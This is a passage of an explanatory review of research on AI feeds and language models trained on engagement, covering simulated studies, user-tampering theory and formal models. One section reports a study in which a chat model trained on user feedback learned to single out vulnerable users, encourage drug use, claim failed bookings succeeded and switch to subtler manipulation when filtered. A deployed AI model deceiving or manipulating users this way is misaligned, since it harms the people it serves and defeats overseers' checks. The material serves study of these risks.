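Only one test used human readers, who compared sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated customers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch sells, but the test didn't measure whether real people would reward false posts. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrication, which would weaken the effect.

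El and Zou also tried to train a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election fine-tuning job, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to attract engagement on social media.

Experiments that use RL in the stricter sense to write posts add little. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a prototype whose "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5, but the test used only six prompts, and its developers call the improvements qualitative observations.

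### Different text for different users

In El and Zou's experiment, one post had to please a majority of readers. A model that knows whom it is writing for can treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how a model uses this knowledge in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied chat assistants rather than feeds, and other language models played all the users.

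The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe. Simulated users asked it for help and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeated with new conversations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use when users wanted approval for it, telling them that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with their political views however extreme they were.

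In these first tests every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy-style conversations. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave the other 98% sensible advice. It still targeted them when the details did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because it would give a good answer to almost any user a tester might imitate.

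The safeguards did not work well either. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, which a reviewer would find harder to spot. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

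The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist but doesn't measure how many there are. It also gives little evidence about long horizons, because training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than training over one or two.

Other work supports part of the finding. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues tested models on human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can lead models to convince people of wrong answers to factual and coding questions. El and Zou's experiments a year later gave more mixed results, with some kinds of harm falling after training. One likely reason is that their simulated readers weren't designed to reward falsehood, so lying didn't always earn a model a better response.

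### Rewriting news with polarisation in the reward

If a language model trained for engagement writes more divisive text, engineers can try adding a penalty for divisiveness to the training goal. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, did this with news. They took 13,508 widely shared articles from *The New York Times* and had GPT-4o-mini rate each from 1 to 10 for engagement and for polarisation, meaning how politically divisive the text is. They did not measure how readers felt about the other party.

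Articles that scored one point higher for engagement scored about 1.1 points higher for polarisation, and adjusting for topic barely changed this. When people rated about 1,000 of the articles, the pattern was the same, with an increase of 0.7 points. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to make every article more engaging. Average engagement rose from 7.68 to 8.99, and polarisation rose from 5.53 to 5.89, although the researchers had not asked for more polarisation.

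Their remedy was a form of preference training. In the ordinary version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example consists of an article, a more engaging rewrite and a less engaging one, and training shifts probability towards the more engaging rewrite. The researchers' version has a second set of pairs, sorted by polarisation, from which the system learns a score for how calm a text is. If the more engaging rewrite is also the more divisive one, training pushes towards it less strongly. The overall goal is a weighted sum, like a ranking score:

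*w₁ × engagement − w₂ × polarisation − β × drift from the starting model*

With enough weight on engagement, a divisive rewrite can still beat a calmer one that is slightly less engaging.

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in both ways and had Google's Gemini compare the results with the originals on 983 articles that they had kept out of training:

| Average change from the original article | Engagement | Polarisation |
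|---|---|---|
| Trained on engagement alone | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Trained on both, with equal weights | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The second model kept 83% of the gain in engagement with less than half the increase in polarisation. It did so mainly by changing features that matter more for polarisation than for engagement, such as provocative language and one-sidedness. Its articles were still more divisive than the originals.

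Reducing polarisation further meant losing a lot of engagement. The researchers trained nine versions with different weights. On average, raising the polarisation weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. A publisher with no competitors might accept that loss of engagement, but one competing for readers in a feed ranked by engagement would have a reason not to.

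The articles were judged by ratings, not reader clicks, and most of the ratings came from language models, though human raters supported the main findings. The rewrites used for training came from GPT-4o-mini, so the trained model learned what GPT-4o-mini treats as engaging. Training on real clicks might favour different wording, perhaps with a worse trade-off. The method also depends on someone deciding to measure polarisation, just as Kuaishou had to identify content farms before it could penalise them.

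### Generated posts in real feeds

Of the trained models described here, only Meta's has written for the public, but many generated posts reach feeds in other ways. 404 Media reported in 2024 that Facebook's recommender was spreading AI-generated images and text from people trying to earn money, because such posts increased engagement and time on the site. Even without training a model, people who post dozens of generated pictures can see which ones do well and generate more like them.

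It is less clear that AI writing itself draws more engagement. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares posts written with and without AI. The estimated association with comments is 0.953 across all posts, but only 0.190 when comparing posts by the same author. Most of the association therefore reflects which authors use AI. The rest could come from the AI's wording, or from authors using AI for the posts they care most about.

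Meta intends to supply generated content itself. In October 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that AI-generated material would become a new category in the company's feeds, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, Meta had launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. Meta's managers said that retention looked good and usage was growing every week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. Zuckerberg also planned to add a large body of such content to the main recommender, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*.

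In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg described a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" on Instagram, made with Meta's new Muse Image and Muse Video models (Benzinga, *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Create An 'Infinite' Instagram*, 2026). Meta also said that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels and passes information about its topic and tone to the ranking system.

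It is unclear from these statements whether Meta trains the Muse models on viewers' behaviour. Meta could generate many videos and let the ranker pick among them, so that engagement would affect what people see but not what the generator learns to make. Or it could train the generator on watch time, as it trained AdLlama on clicks. The generator would then learn from how viewers respond to its own videos. When content is made for one person at a time, there may also be no advertiser to check each item before it appears.

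## Theory and simulation: whether a feed gains by changing its users

When a company trains a model on people's responses, the model can earn more reward by finding or writing posts that suit its users better. It can also earn more if the users themselves change and start responding to more of what it shows them. User tampering means changing people's preferences or opinions because the change raises later engagement. The argument that RL leads to it has three steps:

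1. Posts change what people like and believe.
2. Some people are easier to engage than others, for instance because they reliably click on one kind of post.
3. A system rewarded for engagement over a long period therefore does better if it turns more users into people of that kind, and training will find policies that do this.

Few people dispute the first two steps, since newspapers change their readers and every service has heavy and light users. They dispute the third because training may not find a change that would raise the reward if that change is too small or too slow, or loses too many clicks. If training does find it, nobody at the company has to intend the result or even know about it.

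### From salted snacks to political extremes

Albanie and colleagues made the argument in 2017, comparing a feed to a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner could ask people to buy another, or put up adverts showing happy customers. A cleverer owner hands out free snacks so salty that everyone gets thirsty. They call this a third-order manipulation, because it is indirect and the customers don't see how it works. In their online examples, a service that advertises energy drinks shows a student posts that wear them out, and one that advertises a dating site encourages a group of friends to exclude somebody, because lonely people respond better to dating adverts.

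Albanie and colleagues thought software could find tricks like these because it had already done so in games. A Google system trained on an Atari boxing game learned that it could always win by trapping its opponent in a corner. Engineers can restart a game millions of times from the same point, but a company can't do that with a user. Their paper also describes companies that learned by trial and error, during the 2016 US election, that fake political stories earned the most clicks. In that case people did the learning, not software, and the stories may have worked because they matched what readers already believed.

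The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The consequences he listed included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

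A feed can get more clicks from a user whose clicks are easier to predict. Suppose one user clicks on any political post with a probability of 0.5, and another clicks on left-wing posts with a probability of 0.9 and right-wing posts with a probability of 0.1. Shown an even mix, both would click on half the posts on average. If the feed can choose which ten posts to show each user, it still gets an average of five clicks from the first, but it can get nine from the second by showing only left-wing posts.

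Predictable users are not always valuable to a feed, though. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but has no value to it. It is also unclear whether people with extreme views are more valuable overall, since they may click reliably on one side's politics but ignore the recipes and football that fill much of an ordinary feed.

Russell was more careful in an interview published as the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He said that feeds turn people into somebody "more susceptible to clicking", which avoids the problem with predictability. He also said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". When asked whether the algorithms were destroying society, he answered that nobody outside the companies knows, because the companies keep the data to themselves.

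### Why short-sighted training may not prevent it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making a feed's ranking myopic, so that the system gets no credit for what users do later, can fail to stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in the data it receives. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and make those who remain more interested in such articles.

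Such shifts can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with systems that improve their scores through a shift their designers did not want. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the system's performance, and *hidden* if the system would still not learn that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and training. Myopic training does not remove the incentive to change users, but is supposed to keep it hidden.

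To test whether it stays hidden, they built a small game that a system plays against its own past choices. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a point. A system that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like giving up a click today to have a more engaged user tomorrow. A system with a discount factor of 0 counts only the immediate reward, so it should never cooperate.

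An ordinary policy gradient with a discount factor of 0 defected, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the copies were compared, so they were kept and duplicated.

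Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed, although it had no copies to compare. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The system mostly repeats its last action, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating comes mainly from steps that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0, while its estimate for defecting comes mainly from steps that followed defection, where the reward is −0.5. Cooperation gets the higher estimate because the system attributes to its current action a benefit that came from its previous one.

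Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small neural network predicted which type of article each visitor would click on. Showing an article increased the visitor's interest in that type. Visitors who liked the top article became more likely to return, and the others less likely. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of reader. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, the audience changed faster, and readers' interests shifted further. This extra shift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

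The simulation shows that comparing systems and keeping the best can make both kinds of change larger. It does not show that real news readers change in these ways, because its designers built both changes into it. The simulation also measured success by how accurately a system predicted users' choices, so a narrower audience directly improved the score, whereas a feed rewarded for clicks gains from predictable users only if they click.

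Companies select rankers in a similar way when they run A/B tests. Each version may optimise only for the next click, but engineers keep the version whose users were more active after a week or two. If one version made people more active by changing them, the engineers would tend to keep it. This selection is much weaker than in the simulation, because a team compares a few versions rather than breeding from dozens, and two weeks leaves little time for users' politics to change. A/B tests are better suited to finding versions that form habits.

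As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a change it causes goes to another system. This largely worked in the small games but not on the simulated news site.

### From recommendation to opinion to click

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turned the general worry into a definition. They used a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from a system's choices to whatever those choices affect. The path that concerns them is:

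*recommendation → the user's hidden opinions → later clicks → reward*

They use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why opinions need their own place in the diagram. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her interest affects her clicks even though the system does not record it, and the articles the system shows her can change that interest.

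Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event would raise its expected reward. The phrase describes cause and effect and does not require the software to want anything. They then define two conditions:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions.
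- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The second definition separates tampering from side effects. A feed may show someone extreme posts only because they get clicks today. It would do the same if users never changed, so this is not tampering, although the posts could radicalise the user and do just as much harm. A feed that shows someone a beginner's guitar lesson because learners go on to watch hundreds more would count as exploiting tampering, even though most people would be glad to learn. The definition is also very hard to apply to a live service, because nobody can train a second policy on real people whose preferences stay fixed.

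Researchers had already proposed fixes for a related problem called reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by altering the rule that calculates it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these fixes don't carry over to feeds, because a feed that changes its users leaves the rule the same. A click is worth one point both before and after the user changes.

Three of those fixes work only if the hidden quantity that defines the correct reward doesn't affect what the system observes next. A feed can't meet this condition, because users' opinions affect their clicks, and past clicks make up much of the state. If engineers removed clicks from the state, RL could no longer learn which recommendations lead to more clicks.

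In principle, engineers could also model each user's preferences at the start and reward the system for showing what the user would have clicked on then, so it would gain nothing by changing the user. But someone who later became interested in politics through friends would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. To avoid this, the engineers would have to distinguish changes caused by the feed from all others, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem.

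### A simulation in which provoking users pays

To test whether training would find such a policy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The feed earns 1 point for a click and 0 otherwise. The simulation has five types of user, from strong left to strong right. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two sources.

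In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each time the feed shows a left-wing or right-wing user a post from the opposing side, the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. They capped this chance at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything. They trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. The recommender's state contained only the number of posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on.

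The policy it learned for left-wing users had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it went back to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on much more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, who did not react to opposing posts, got what they already liked. The same phases appeared with politically one-sided users of types not included in the training.

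A simplified version for the strong left user shows why this pays:

| | Right-wing posts | Left-wing posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing posts throughout | none | 30 at 0.4 | 12 |
| Provoke the user first | 8 at 0.1 | 22 at 0.75 | 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 |

For eight right-wing posts to raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to 0.75, each would have to raise it by about 8%. With the other numbers unchanged, the feed would still gain by provoking the user if that took 16 posts.

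Kasirzadeh and Evans built this backlash into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that people react this way. They based it on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Bail's experiment measured political attitudes. The strategy works only if people with hardened attitudes also click more on their own side's posts, which is a further assumption.

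The simulated users also never leave, whereas someone who opens an app and gets eight posts in a row that they dislike may well close it. In the simplified example with an endless session, provoking the user yields fewer clicks than showing left-wing posts throughout once the chance of the user leaving after each post exceeds about 9%. Discounting future clicks has the same effect, and provoking the user yields more only if the discount factor is above about 0.91. At 0.75, the figure Pinterest used for its video feed, provoking the user would yield 0.66 discounted clicks, compared with 1.6 for showing left-wing posts throughout.

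Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a cruder one that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has earned the most clicks per post. The crude policy earned about as many clicks. They find this alarming, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. A sceptic could reply that tampering gained little even in a simulation designed to reward it. The comparison doesn't show how much tampering gains, because the crude policy also shows some opposing posts by chance and benefits from the backlash they cause. A policy that never showed them would have been a better benchmark.

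### Penalising changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to design a feed that avoids such effects. The plan is to train a model on users' past choices, use it to predict how a new policy would change their preferences, and penalise the policy during training if the change looks suspicious.

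This requires some idea of which changes are acceptable. Forbidding all of them would be absurd, as Russell pointed out in the World Economic Forum interview, because even reading the *Financial Times* changes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues specify two "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and treat large departures from these as a warning. One is no change at all. The other is whatever change would occur if the user's feed were random, which they use to approximate life without a recommender.

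They then give each post the user picks three scores, based on the user's current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. If a feed turns a gardener into a fan of conspiracy videos, the videos score well on the current preferences and badly on the other two. The sum of the three scores replaces plain engagement as the reward.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. At each step these users adjust their preferences towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. This matches Russell's claim about predictable users, but again as an assumption. These are the results when the researchers trained on the simulated users directly:

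| Posts scored by | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

On the combined score, ordinary RL did 35% worse than myopic ranking, which did 40% worse than RL with the penalty. Ordinary RL moved users' preferences far from their starting point and concentrated them in one small region. Myopic ranking's short horizon weakened this effect but did not prevent it.

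The ranking on the combined score is unsurprising, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised policy to maximise that score. On engagement alone, ordinary RL beat myopic ranking by 31%. Adding the penalty to RL cut engagement by 30%, to 8% below that of unpenalised myopic ranking. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but companies launch changes that raise time spent by 0.1%, and few would give up 8%. The loss on a real feed is unknown, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which RL's incentive to change people would affect its behaviour.

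A company could not look up its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. RL trained and penalised using this model scored 15.52 when tested on the simulated users, almost as well as before, while RL without the penalty scored 3.36. The model had estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice its actual score. A company relying on these estimates would have picked the better policy, but it would have badly underestimated how harmful the other one was by this measure.

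The method also assumes that a random feed shows reasonably well how people change "naturally". Nobody uses a random feed in ordinary life, and one on a large service would be strange and perhaps unpleasant. The method would also penalise a good recommendation that led someone to take up a worthwhile new interest.

Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences. This does not require giving it an incentive to preserve them, so people can still change their minds after reading good arguments. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, but have not tested, a way to pursue this aim by combining several models in one feed. An ordinary predictive model would represent the user, and RL would be used only for models that represent other interests, such as those of the people who make the posts.

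### Could today's feeds find such a policy?

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for evidence for Russell's claim. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, Freitas-Groff argued, so the gain would be hard to distinguish from the noise in human behaviour and small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

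For a large service, noise is the less serious of these two obstacles. Suppose one opposing post raises a user's chance of clicking on each later post from 5% to 5.05%. Over the next 20 posts, that adds an average of 0.01 clicks, which is too small to detect in any one person's behaviour. But an experiment with about 150,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest feeds have hundreds of millions of users.

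It is harder to tell whether the later gain would exceed the immediate loss of clicks. If the opposing post has a 1% chance of a click and the post it replaces has a 5% chance, showing it loses an average of 0.04 clicks immediately. At 0.01 extra clicks per 20 posts, the effect would have to last for 80 posts to make up that loss, and the system would have to credit the opposing post with clicks that far ahead. Tampering would recover the lost clicks sooner if the opposing post were itself popular, but then a myopic ranker would show it too, so its presence in the feed would not be evidence of tampering.

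Few published systems credit a post for effects that come so much later, and those that do may still miss this strategy. Kuaishou's system for pairs of users and authors, for example, counts only a user's later encounters with the same author. If a post made a user more eager to read the author's opponents, the system would not credit the post for that.

Feeds could still be trained to maximise engagement over longer periods. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues list return visits among the rewards they would like to add. Kuaishou already trains a policy to bring users back to the app quickly, though this policy sets the weights in the ranking score rather than choosing individual posts. Training could lead it to give replies more weight because that brings some people back sooner. If they came back sooner because arguments had made them angrier and more attached to the app, the policy would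 be increasing later engagement by changing users, even without planning a sequence of political posts.

A feed would not need to measure anyone's opinions to do this. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender could infer which way a user leaned, and gain from the backlash, using only counts of posts and clicks. Real feeds have far more detailed records. But they also have far more posts to choose from, and real opinions respond to work, family and the news as well as to the feed, so a policy that training reliably finds in a small simulation might never emerge on a live service.

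In two recent models, another obstacle is that users can resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who notice their views drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on these users' opinions. In simulations from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user with an opinion of −1 keeps getting posts at +1, and the service earns least when the user responds by consuming less. If people behave like this, the lost engagement gives a long-horizon system an incentive not to push their opinions too far.

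But people can only resist a change that they notice and dislike. Russell said in the 2022 interview that users turned into extremists by a feed would not resent it, because they would believe their new views were right and their old ones mistaken. On his account, users are therefore least likely to resist a feed when it has changed them this much. Neither model measures how many real users notice their opinions drifting.

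### Looking for it in real users

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of user tampering on a live feed. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the companies' later reports on RL contain no data on users' opinions. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' chat assistants, but these learned to recognise simulated users who were already vulnerable, not to make users vulnerable.

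Records of what people click on can't settle the question, because several other processes produce similar records. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) argues that people's choices tend to narrow over time even without a recommender. In its simulations, recommendations made each person's choices more varied but different people's choices more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that a recommender can change what people interact with without changing their underlying preferences, especially over short periods.

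Users' preferences can also change without any planning by the system. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a loop in which an algorithm learns that a user slightly prefers one item to another, shows the preferred item more often, and so collects more data about it. In the model, recommending these favourites aggressively narrows the range of items users prefer. An ordinary predictive ranker can have this effect even if it is not rewarded for later engagement. Because the system has not changed users' tastes in order to gain later clicks, this would not count as tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition.

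*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (June 2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign put more of one category of content into users' feeds. Engagement with that category stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender rather than to a change in users' tastes. The recommender had rarely shown these users the category, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender kept showing the category to users who had responded well.

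If this explanation is right, the users already liked the content and the feed had only just detected that preference. A similar rise in clicks on partisan posts could likewise mean either that the feed had made a user more partisan or that it had detected that the user was already partisan. To tell the two apart, researchers need to track users' beliefs as well as their clicks. Aridor and colleagues called for such data in 2019.

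## Formal models: what follows when clicks and shares stand in for what users want

User tampering requires a system that gains by changing people. But a feed can also serve its users badly just by treating what they do as evidence of what they want, even if their tastes and opinions stay the same and the software optimises only for the next click. In three formal models, that evidence is misleading for three different reasons.

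### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start with a company that wants to benefit its users but can't observe benefit, so it maximises the length of their sessions. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest loved them or is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

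The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The impulsive side reacts first. If a post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides. Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit entirely from the reflective side's point of view, using four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of a post while the reflective side is still interested.
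- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead, in the time one post takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session begins with posts that the reflective side wants, 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. Once it has had enough, the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive side is hooked. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs the user *W*. In total:

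*session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it doesn't if the expected benefit is negative. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 3, the formulas give:

| Content of the feed | *p* | *q* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 posts | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 posts | 3 |
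| Very moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 posts | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 posts | 12 |

The last two feeds both produce sessions of six posts, but one gives the user nothing and the other gives three times the original benefit. A company that records only session lengths can't tell them apart. If it raises *p*, the moreishness of the posts, above 0.8, the expected benefit turns negative and the user stops opening the app. As *p* rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can vary only *p*, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. They compare this pattern to heavy users suddenly announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

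A ranker can raise a feed's *p* by changing the mix of posts, even if nobody makes a more moreish one. Suppose science videos have a *p* of 0.2 and celebrity gossip has a *p* of 0.8. An even mix of the two behaves like a feed with a *p* of 0.5, and showing more gossip raises it further.

Some moreishness can be good for the user, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then peaks when *p* is about 0.29 and sessions are 2.4 posts long. As *p* rises further, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.85 and sessions are 7.7 posts long.

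For any range of content, if the posts that produce the longest sessions are not the ones that benefit users most, they are either more moreish than those posts or hold the reflective side's interest for longer while giving it less value per post. A long series of instructional videos does the second, without any impulsive scrolling, when one short video would have been enough. With *p* at zero, posts with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 produce two-post sessions with a benefit of 4, while posts with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8 produce five-post sessions with a benefit of 2.5. But if no posts are very moreish and all have about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as possible.

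These conclusions assume that the reflective side is right about what is good for the user. If people who scroll for an hour are doing what they want to do, *p* is in effect zero, and the only remaining problem is padding, as in the instructional-video example. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate *p* for any real service, although auditors have measured gaps between what people engage with and what they say they want.

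They do suggest two ways a company could look for the problem. It could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could also check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. Users with better things to do (a higher *W*) leave first, so their leaving is an early sign of the problem. This is a point in favour of retention as a target, since a company that tracked return visits would have a reason to stop before the benefit ran out.

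However, users in the model correctly predict how a session will turn out. Someone who opens the app planning to stay two minutes, stays for forty, and expects to stay only two the next day could keep coming back even though the sessions leave them worse off. Retention would then be a much weaker safeguard.

Break reminders offer another test of the model. In the model, a reminder works like a post with no impulsive appeal, so the reflective side decides whether to stay, and many people should leave if the feed is very moreish. TikTok's prompt reduced teenagers' daily use by only a minute and a half. At face value that suggests a low *p*, but teenagers may have dismissed the prompt as automatically as they scrolled.

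### When the people who share are not typical

The user with conflicting preferences is harmed only by their own scrolling. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) instead models users whose likes and shares change what everyone else reads.

People in this model want to learn about something that has a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their opinions form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions of the available articles. Users can see which side an article is on but must click to find out how far it goes. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. After each user, the software sorts the list again by popularity:

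*popularity = clicks + η × highlights*

A highlight is a like, share or similar action, and η (eta) is its weight relative to a click. Users highlight only articles close to their own opinion, and users with extreme opinions highlight much more often. In the simplest version of the formula, a user exactly in the middle never highlights anything, a user one standard deviation from the middle is willing to highlight 39% of the time, and a user two standard deviations away is willing to 86% of the time.

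Suppose 100 people click on each of two articles. Ten of them highlight the first, which is measured, and thirty highlight the second, which is one-sided:

| Weight on a highlight (η) | Popularity of the measured article | Popularity of the one-sided article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 |
| 10 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

As η grows, the order depends less on what people read and more on what the most committed users endorse. The one-sided article moves up the list, where people of all opinions are more likely to click on it. Some of them also highlight it, which moves it further up.

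In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Misinformation here is the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on. Polarisation is the gap between the average positions of the articles that left-wing and right-wing users click on. Both are measures of what users read, not of how they feel about the other side.

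Engagement also rises, because users with extreme opinions find more articles near the top that they want to highlight. But every user in the model clicks on exactly one article, whatever the order, so all the extra engagement comes from highlights. Moderates who tire of the list cannot close the app. If they could, a high η might lose the company more than it gained.

The harmful effects of η depend on extreme users highlighting more than others. Germano and colleagues also consider the case where everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most of the people who highlight are then moderates, and a higher η moves articles near the truth up the list. Misinformation and polarisation both fall, while engagement still rises.

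Which case applies seems to depend on the subject. The paper draws on a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of over 10 million US Facebook users. Shares of political and other serious news clustered at both ends of the ideological spectrum, but shares of sport and entertainment did not. The same weight on shares could therefore do harm in politics but improve a list of restaurant reviews.

In the model, the truth also lies in the middle of public opinion, so extreme articles are inaccurate by definition. If most people are wrong and a committed minority is right, giving extra weight to the minority's shares might bring readers closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that their results may change if the line dividing the two sides is far from the truth.

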